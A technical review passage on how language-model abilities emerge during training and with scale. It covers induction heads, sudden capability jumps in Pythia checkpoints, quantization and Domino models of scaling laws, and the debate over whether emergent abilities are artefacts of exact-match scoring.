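Language models also develop circuits in a short stretch of training, without first memorising their data. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has appeared earlier in the text. An attention head gives a weight to each earlier position and adds a weighted mixture of the information stored there to the current position. Continuing a pattern takes two such steps. Suppose a text contains "attention", split into the tokens "atten" and "tion", and "atten" appears again later.

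1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The position of "tion" now also holds the information that "atten" came before.
2. At the second "atten", the induction head gives most of its weight to positions that hold this information. It therefore picks out "tion" and raises its probability.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's probability.

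"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 Transformers through training and measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts late in a text than early on, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. This difference rose from less than 0.22 bits to about 0.58 bits between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change made a visible bump in the training loss. One-layer models, which cannot carry out an induction head's two steps in sequence, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

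The change was visible in predictions of individual tokens. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a model became better at finishing the repeated name "Dursleys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" earlier in the paragraph.

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, such as the model learning to use its layers in sequence. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's information into the key, the label it matches against. This lets a single layer form an induction head, and one-layer models with the change developed in-context learning. Models with more layers developed it earlier than they had without the change. In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated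 almost all in-context learning. The team did not run this removal test on its largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlational.

The transition also depends on which tokens count towards the loss. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes training in which the loss excluded the tokens that an induction head could predict. The sudden change did not appear, although a weaker form of the matching pattern survived. The paper also describes copying one layer's output from a partly trained model into an untrained one. Some later heads, still with random weights, then showed the matching pattern, and several of them were among the strongest at it in the fully trained model. The random starting weights may therefore influence which heads learn the pattern.

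### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, asked when emergent abilities appear in different training runs. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 saved checkpoints per run, using ten seeds each for models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

Each test used a single prompt $x$ with one correct next token $y^*$. The tasks were to copy a string, complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, and finish a sentence with the right name. In the name task, Mary and John go shopping and John hands someone a drink, so the missing name has to be Mary. An ability counted as having emerged if the correct token was the model's most likely output at the end of training. Its point of emergence was the first checkpoint at which this was true:

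$$t^*=\min\Big\{t:\ \arg\max_y\,p_t(y\mid x)=y^*\Big\}$$

The researchers found this point by binary search, which requires testing only about eight checkpoints, and checked that models did not later lose the ability. Since most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, they estimated the onset as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. For an ability first seen at step 20,000, the estimate is step 19,500.

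Models of the same size learned the copying task at very different times, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds succeeded. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the sudden improvement was not only a result of scoring answers as right or wrong.

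To find what had changed, the team ran the prompt through the first successful checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern, the weights it gives to earlier positions. They then inserted these patterns into the previous checkpoint one head at a time, changing nothing else, and ranked the heads by how much each pattern raised the probability of the correct token. Inserting the top 16 patterns together closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. No single head was enough; copying, for example, needed one head that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the token to be copied.

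The earlier checkpoint could evidently already use the right information if its attention pointed to the right place. This is stronger evidence than seeing two changes happen together. But the checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart, so the test doesn't show how long the rest of the network had been ready. The team also chose the 16 heads using the same prompt they tested them on. Different prompts for the same task emerged at different points, although the heads involved overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance.

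### Testing the bottleneck on artificial tasks

Baherwani and colleagues built a task with a known ideal attention pattern, because no one knows the ideal pattern for ordinary text. The input is a string of 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits is the parity of three particular input bits. In matrix form, the output for input $x$ is $Ax$ modulo 2, where each row of $A$ contains three ones. For each output bit, the model has to discover which three input bits matter, out of 560 possible combinations.

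The loss of a one-layer Transformer showed long plateaus and sudden drops, as in deep linear networks. At each drop, the model learned one row of $A$. The researchers examined one drop closely and found that two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the right positions. Models trained with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

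The researchers then added a multiple of $A$ to the attention scores, which pushed every head towards the correct positions. The plateaus vanished, and the model learned the task almost at once. Even when each output depended on eight bits, the assisted model finished in under 1,000 steps, while the ordinary model had barely begun to learn after 10,000. Calculating the parity was therefore easy compared with finding the relevant bits.

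Patterns of medium density were the hardest to learn. This fits the idea of a search, because there are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions out of 16, but only 16 ways to choose one and one way to choose all 16. Longer inputs also made the search harder. In a second task, each output depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row of a grid. With rows of 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was no more complicated than with short rows. With the attention scores adjusted, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

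More heads also helped, and the researchers suggest that each head searches separately. If each head had a 1% chance of finding a pattern in a given period, the chance that at least one would find it would be 8% with eight heads and 72% with 128. This could partly explain why larger language models learn these tasks earlier. But extra layers made the parity task harder. The artificial patterns also depend only on position, whereas an induction head has to respond to content.

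### Progress beneath a flat loss

A network can change internally while its loss stays nearly flat. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search. No model saw an example twice, so there was no memorised training set, unlike in grokking. On six of the tasks, the best loss changed little over a wide range of training compute and then fell rapidly.

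Naidu and colleagues knew the standard algorithm for each task, so they could look for its intermediate results inside the networks. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. On the addition task, the probes could read some of the carries while the loss was still flat. The team calls these "quiet features".

Binary addition shows why such a feature can leave the loss unchanged. Each output bit is the parity of two input bits and a carry. A network that computes the carry but has not learned to combine the two input bits still predicts the output at chance, with a loss of one bit. The carry lowers the loss only once the network can also combine the input bits. Naidu and colleagues suggest a similar all-or-nothing explanation for the plateaus on their other tasks.

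They also checked whether networks use these features. In a network that added 16-bit numbers almost perfectly, erasing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. Erasing another feature, the next bit of the first number, did nothing in the 16-bit network but severely impaired a 32-bit one. These tests used networks that had already learned the task, so they show that the finished computation depends on a feature, but not that the feature's early appearance led to the later drop in loss. Many quiet features also became harder to read in the runs with the most compute, perhaps because those networks represent the steps differently.

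A skill can get worse while the overall loss improves. In *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), the Mary-and-John task required Pythia models to choose between the two names. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model fell to 32% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, while its loss on ordinary text kept falling. Nine further runs with different seeds or data orders showed the same dip. Heads that copy the repeated name, "John", had formed before the head that suppresses it. Transplanting the mature suppressing head into the early checkpoint produced 35 to 68% of the eventual improvement, depending on the model's size.

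### Predicting which circuits will form

These experiments explain what holds training back on particular tasks, but nearly all of them start from knowledge of the finished solution. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the trained network, and Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from a checkpoint that had already succeeded. Naidu and colleagues looked for steps of textbook algorithms. Truong and colleagues came closer to a forecast by estimating the grokking delay at the moment of memorisation, with an average error of 35%, but they already knew the rule for each task.

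No one has a list of the circuits to watch for in a frontier language model. Many of its skills have no textbook algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse a single layer trained on a single task. Baherwani and colleagues tested elementary skills in models of up to 410 million parameters, and leave open whether larger models learn more sophisticated skills in the same way. Even a complete list of circuits might not let us predict when each one forms. In the parity task, the researchers had written down every row in advance, but the order in which a model learned them still depended on the seed.

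## Why total loss falls smoothly while single skills appear abruptly

The skills Baherwani and colleagues followed in Pythia models appeared abruptly, between one checkpoint and the next. Yet a language model's total loss usually falls smoothly, both during a training run and from smaller models to larger ones. One explanation is that the total averages over so many skills that no single jump is visible. Jumps in benchmark scores are a separate problem because they also depend on the scoring rule.

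### The scaling law

Researchers describe the smooth fall with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the test losses of many finished runs. The best-known version comes from DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}}+\frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. $A$ and $B$ set the sizes of the other two terms, and the exponents $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ set how quickly those terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

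The power-law shape has held across many studies, but the exponents are less certain. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes two fits to the same Chinchilla runs. Both give an $\alpha_N$ of about 0.34, but $\alpha_D$ is about 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in a later replication. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data with the first exponent and about 6.5 times as much with the second.

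Leaving out $E$ changes the exponents even more. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured an exponent of 0.083 for the total loss of six Pythia models, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and co-authors reported in 2020. These values can be consistent with 0.34. If the parameter term makes up a quarter of the total loss, an exponent of 0.34 for that term gives an apparent exponent of about 0.085 for the total loss. Michaud and colleagues left a seventh, larger Pythia model that did not follow the trend out of the fit.

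The formula also assumes fresh data. Because it adds separate terms for model size and data, it predicts that going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens will lower the loss by the same amount at every model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters that made many passes over their data. The benefit of more unique data grew with model size, and a formula that links the two terms fitted much better.

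### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues proposed a way for abrupt learning to produce a power law. They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a quantum or not. They also assume that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the share of examples that need quantum $k$ follows a power law:

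$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each example needs exactly one quantum, and its loss is $b$ before the network learns that quantum and $a$ afterwards. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\;\approx\;a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

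The sum runs over the quanta the network still lacks. Replacing it with an integral gives $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$, so the excess loss is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters $C$, a network with $N$ parameters has room for $N/C$ quanta. Its excess loss is then proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, so $\alpha_N=\alpha$.

To find how loss scales with data, suppose a network needs to see $\tau$ examples of a quantum to learn it. A dataset of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ examples of quantum $k$, so the last quantum learned is the one with $Dp_n=\tau$. Since $p_n$ is proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$, $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and the excess loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent because each new quantum is rarer than the last, so it takes more data to learn but no more parameters to store.

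A different argument applies to models that see each example only once, because the number of training steps limits them. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the exponent for steps is also $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

The table shows this calculation for $\alpha=1$, with a loss of 1 bit on examples whose quantum is missing and 0 on the rest. Each quantum takes 1,000 parameters and 100 examples.

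| Quanta learned | Parameters needed | Examples needed | Average loss (bits) | Share of remaining loss that the next quantum removes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 164 | 0.39 | 39 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 16,400 | 0.058 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.64 million | 0.0060 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 164 million | 0.00061 | 0.1 |

When the network learns quantum 101, the loss on the examples that need it drops from 1 bit to 0. Those examples make up only 0.006% of the total, so the average loss falls by 1% of the remaining loss. On a graph of the average loss, the drops from the first few quanta would be visible, and the later ones would merge into a smooth curve.

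### A test on artificial tasks

To check that real networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues combined 500 parity tasks in one dataset. Control bits in each example show which task applies, and the answer is the parity of three particular bits out of 100. Task frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha=0.4$. Networks with one hidden layer learned each task abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss followed a power law in parameters, data and training steps.

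Not all the exponents matched the theory. For training steps, the theory predicted 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the networks gave about 0.45. Learning time grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ rather than $p_k^{-1}$, so rare tasks took less extra time than expected. Using the measured growth in the derivation raises the prediction only to about 0.35, which explains less than half of the gap.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured how much averaging smooths the loss curve. When a network was trained on 64 parity tasks of different frequencies, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median fall for a single task.

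Both experiments used data with separate skills built in. They show that many jumps can add up to a smooth power law, but not that language has this structure.

### Looking for separate skills in language models

Michaud and colleagues examined the losses of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped at a single model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes, which the theory can explain only by supposing that these tokens need several quanta. Even the sharp drops could be noise, because each size was trained only once.

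They also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped those with similar gradients, because tokens predicted by the same mechanism should have gradients that affect the same parameters. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence. Many groups made sense, though not all, and most consisted of repeated instances of one token, which the model predicted for similar reasons each time. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, object that such groups often do not correspond to interpretable skills.

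The sizes of the groups give a rough test of the power law. The Pythia exponent of 0.083 implies that group size should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Even an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both 0.083 and the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34. On the parity data, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The Pythia result is compatible with the theory, but also with many others.

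### Breakthroughs hidden in the loss curve

Grouping tokens by their loss curves is another way to look for skills, but a token that needs several skills has a mixed curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore also divided the loss by direction in parameter space. If the parameters change by $\Delta\theta$ between two checkpoints, the part of the change in loss on example $x$ that belongs to a direction $v$ is approximately

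$$\big(v\cdot\nabla L_x\big)\,\big(v\cdot\Delta\theta\big)$$

plus a correction for curvature. They used directions of high curvature, and dropped those along which the average loss did not fall over the whole run. For each remaining direction, they added up the changes over training and grouped examples whose totals changed at similar times.

The first test used a Transformer with 9 million parameters that added three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by ordinary loss separated the digit positions but could not isolate carrying, the step in which a 1 passes to the next column. At most 51% of the examples in any group involved a carry. Dividing the loss by direction produced a group in which 97% of the examples involved one. In 35.5% of the groups formed this way, the main change came after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. None of the groups based on ordinary loss changed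 that late.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups with grammatical themes, such as noun phrases that rename the noun before them. The researchers refined the labels by hand.

These results show that a flat average can hide changes on particular kinds of examples. They are weaker evidence that the changes are abrupt. The test for a breakthrough finds the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. A sudden improvement along one direction can also coincide with a decline along another, so the model's predictions may change smoothly. Kangaslahti and colleagues found smooth curves when they plotted the ordinary loss for the same groups.

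### Do models learn skills in the same order?

If the data determine which skills are most useful, different models should learn them in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this with 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 that combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Using checkpoints from four families of open models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, they recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

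The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, then changes of letter case, changes of word form, translation, and finally harder or combined tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, with a low of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of this agreement may come from tasks that neither model in a pair learned, because all unlearned tasks tied for last place. The correlations also dropped considerably when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

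In Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, by contrast, the order in which the network learned the output bits depended on the random seed. Every bit counted equally towards the loss, so nothing in the data favoured learning one before another. The 91 language tasks differ widely in difficulty and probably in how often ordinary text requires them.

Liu and colleagues did not measure how often text requires each task, so the shared order does not confirm that frequency determines the order. They also reconstructed the learning curves of combined tasks from those of tasks with similar internal representations. This requires the other tasks' accuracy at the same point in training, so it can fill in a missing curve but cannot forecast future learning.

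### Skills that depend on other skills

The quantization model treats skills as independent, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that a combined task usually appeared no earlier than its parts, with exceptions in 22 of 76 cases. In three of those, the combined task appeared before both parts. A model may therefore sometimes learn a combination directly, or the tested parts may not be the steps it uses.

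Minniti and colleagues extend the theory to skills that depend on one another. In their version, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty given what the network already knows, and inversely proportional to how often examples require it. Learning to compute $x^8$ is hard from scratch but easier for a network that can already square a number, because squaring three times gives $x^8$.

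In one experiment, a network learned a task whose answer is 1 unless two parities are both 1. One parity was specific to the task, and the other was shared with other tasks. When the network had learned only the specific parity, its loss stopped falling at half a bit. That parity is 0 half the time, so the answer is 1. The rest of the time, the answer depends on the shared parity, which the network could not yet compute, so it had to guess. The loss fell again once the network learned the shared parity.

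Changing how often tasks appeared in the data could also reverse the order in which the network learned them. The network learned a simple task before a combined task built on it when the combined task was only slightly more common, but it usually learned the combined task first when that task was five times as common.

### The Domino model

*Physics of Skill Learning* questions the assumption that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. In one experiment, a network trained with Adam learned two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn.

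The paper attributes this to the optimiser. Suppose a common skill contributes a slope of 10 to some parameter and a rare skill contributes −1, for a total of 9. Plain SGD uses the total, so the rare skill still has a small effect. An optimiser that uses only the sign of the total takes the same step as it would for the common skill alone, so the rare skill has no effect. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's slope vanishes and the rare skill determines the full step. Adam behaves partly like such an optimiser.

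In the extreme case, which the paper calls the Domino model, the network learns skills one after another, and each takes the same time. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of steps, so the exponent for steps is $\alpha$, the same as for parameters. The quantization model instead gives $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ for steps.

The Chinchilla fits do not settle which model is right. With $\alpha_N=0.34$, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of about 0.25 and the Domino model predicts 0.34. The original estimate of 0.28 is closer to the quantization model's prediction, and the replication's 0.37 is closer to the Domino model's. On the parity tasks, exponents for the best-performing Adam settings mostly fell between the two predictions. The exponents also changed with Adam's settings, so they do not depend on the data alone.

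### Power laws without separate skills

A smooth power law can arise without abrupt learning. One older theory is based on the geometry of the data. If the inputs vary along $d$ independent directions, it treats a network as dividing that $d$-dimensional space into cells and fitting a simple function in each. Halving the cell width takes $2^d$ times as many cells, so the width shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$ and the error falls gradually across the whole space, as a power of $N$. Kernel regression also recovers each component gradually, and its total error can follow a power law.

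*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) takes a middle position. It derives a power-law distribution of subtasks instead of assuming one, and suggests that networks learn many of these subtasks gradually and in parallel.

Other theories rely on superposition, in which a network represents more features or skills than it has dimensions, so that they overlap. *Physics of Skill Learning* models up to 1,000 skills as directions in a parameter space with fewer dimensions than skills. When the frequency of skill $k$ is proportional to $1/k$, as it roughly is for words, both the quantization model and the Domino model predict a parameter exponent of zero. The model with overlapping skills gave about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla, but it is so simple that the match could be a coincidence. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós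 and colleagues, 2026) cites related work in which superposition produced a power law even though the input features did not follow one.

All these theories can produce the observed shape, so we can't use the shape to choose between them. Michaud and colleagues concede that their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth process might explain language-model scaling more simply.

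### Scaling collapse

The scaling law describes final losses, but whole training curves are regular too. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and on small images converted to sequences. Each model trained for the time that makes the best use of computing power at its size. The team subtracted the estimated irreducible loss $E$ from each curve, then rescaled the remaining loss and the training time so that both ended at 1. The curves for different sizes then nearly coincided.

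The scaling law explains why. Training cost is proportional to $N\times D$, and the lowest loss for a given cost occurs where

$$\alpha_N\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}}=\alpha_D\,\frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

At every size, the data term therefore ends up $r=\alpha_N/\alpha_D$ times as large as the parameter term. After a fraction $x$ of training, the rescaled excess loss is

$$\ell(x)=\frac{r\,x^{-\alpha_D}+1}{r+1}$$

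This no longer depends on $N$. For example, if both exponents are 0.34, every model has about 13% more excess loss halfway through training than at the end.

The formula applies to a constant learning rate. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves matched even better. Late in training, the scaled curves differed less between model sizes than the unscaled losses of one model differed between random seeds. Dividing by each run's own final loss removes much of the random variation that persists through the run. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simple model of mini-batch noise.

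The match is a sensitive check on training settings. In fully connected networks, replacing μP with a constant learning rate broke the match even at small sizes, where the final losses were almost identical. But the derivation assumes the power law, so the match cannot explain where the power law comes from or show whether separate skills produce it.

### Predicting the exponent from text

A stronger test would be to predict an exponent from the data and architecture before training any models. Cagnetta and colleagues come closest, for the case where the amount of data is the only limit. They use two properties of text. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context gets longer. With $n$ earlier tokens, the uncertainty above its eventual minimum is proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens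 as the distance $n$ between them grows, which they describe as a decay proportional to $n^{-\beta}$.

With $D$ training tokens, chance errors in the measured correlations are about $1/\sqrt D$ in size. A model can detect a dependence between tokens $n$ apart only if $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than that, so the longest usable context grows as $D^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that context, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains there, which gives

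$$\alpha_D=\frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

If $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.3$, a hundred times as much data extends the usable context tenfold and halves the excess loss, so $\alpha_D$ is 0.15.

The prediction closely matched the measured slopes for two kinds of Transformer on two datasets, simple stories and Wikipedia articles, especially when the models had long contexts. Cagnetta and colleagues did not fit the exponent to the scaling curve. But they could not measure $\gamma$ by counting, because there are far too many possible contexts. They estimated it from how a trained model's loss fell with context length, and got 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. The method therefore still needs at least one well-trained model.

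The formula's only assumption about architecture is that the model learns quickly within its usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. The formula also leaves out $\alpha_N$, the exponent for model size. Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

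## Whether capability jumps with scale are real and predictable

Even if we could predict a model's loss perfectly, we would not know what the model will be able to do. On some benchmarks, small models score no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly do much better. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps come from the models or from the scoring, and about whether anyone could have predicted them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested.

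### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected examples from published results. On a test of short sums and products, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, counts 137 abilities in the full list.

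A flat curve is a poor guide to how larger models will perform. The Word in Context test, for example, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

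Wei and colleagues claimed that the abilities of larger models could not have been predicted by extrapolating the scores of smaller ones. They expected better data to reduce the number of parameters an ability needs, and it has. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, although its training used less computing power.

### How exact-match scoring can create a jump

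Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule produces most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score (%) | Average number of wrong tokens |
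|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 0.1 |

Raising accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 removes half as many errors but adds 49 points.

The same calculation links the score to the scaling law. If the loss per token is $\ell$, measured with natural logarithms, the model gets a token right with probability $e^{-\ell}$ and an answer of $K$ tokens right with probability

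$$Q=e^{-K\ell}$$

An answer twice as long therefore needs half the loss per token to get the same score. If the loss falls with model size as $N^{-0.34}$, halving it takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, so longer answers become possible only at much larger sizes. Alpay and Alakkad (2026) derive the same relation in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*. They also report that, on one task for current models, the exact score stayed near zero until a single system succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly.

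Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model with a true score of 0.1% will get no answers right on about 90% of 100-question tests, so it will usually appear to lack the ability entirely.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores rose sharply with model size on the longer answers. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts, although errors on different tokens are not really independent.

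They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two of its 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the jumps that earlier researchers had identified. BIG-Bench often scores the same test with several metrics, which makes it less likely that this share simply reflects how common those two are. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. They also created a jump on purpose by choosing a strict metric that made small image networks appear to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct pictures.

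### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss improved while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where the answer has no intermediate steps to get right. Multiple-choice scoring turns a gradual change into a step on each question, but the average score jumps only if many of those steps occur at similar model sizes, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

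In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei gave examples of jumps that are harder to attribute to scoring. When models had to turn phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself had a large kink that results from smaller models did not suggest. On some other tasks, metrics that give partial credit rose sharply at the same model size as exact match. Performance on some tasks also got worse over several model sizes and then improved abruptly.

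He also argued that the exact answer is often what matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use. Counting wrong digits can also be misleading. If the correct total is 8,315, an answer of 3,315 has only one wrong digit but is off by 5,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the mirage argument does not rule out strict metrics, since its only claim is that a jump is not mysterious if a smoother metric makes it predictable.

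The two sides therefore agree, despite the word "mirage," that a model can improve steadily at predicting each token and still become useful quite suddenly. They mainly disagree about whether researchers can use the steady improvement to forecast that jump in usefulness, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

Sometimes a continuous metric jumps too. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the example of parity, where the loss drops as abruptly as the error. In Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia models, the probability of the correct token jumped. Both jumps happened during training rather than between model sizes. If only some runs of a given size learn a skill, comparing single runs can also make chance differences look like an effect of scale.

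### Do abilities appear at a particular loss?

A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger model trained on less. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets.

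Models with the same loss had similar scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems. Du and colleagues suggest that these tasks are simply harder.

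They repeated the analysis on the two exams with continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. The probability of the correct option started to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, before the models had learned any answers. Suppose a model knows nothing and always gives option A a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. If the correct answers are spread evenly, its average Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. If it learns to give every option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75 without it knowing any answers. A smooth improvement in the Brier score can therefore come from better-calibrated guessing, which weakens the argument that such an improvement shows a jump to be an illusion.

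In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores climbed gradually after models passed the threshold. This supports the claim that flat scores are a poor basis for forecasts, but not the claim that abilities appear all at once. The evidence for the threshold comes mainly from three long training runs, of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The 28 smaller-scale runs stayed close to chance on the four hard datasets.

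To use a threshold $\eta$ as a forecast, one can combine it with the scaling law. With a fixed amount of data and a lowest possible loss of $L_\infty$, a model crosses the threshold when

$$N\ge N_0\,(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

where $N_0$ and $\alpha_N$ come from fitting the loss. This is sensitive to small errors. If $\alpha_N$ is 0.34 and the gap between $\eta$ and $L_\infty$ is really 0.4 instead of 0.5, the model has to be 1.9 times as large. A bigger difficulty is that researchers can find $\eta$ only after some model has crossed it. The value also doesn't carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits it.

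### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

On a multiple-choice question, the correct option can become more likely and the model can still switch to a wrong answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the steps of scoring:

1. The model assigns a probability to each option as a continuation of the question.
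2. The scoring program divides each probability by the total for all the options.
3. The answer counts as correct if the right option has the largest share.

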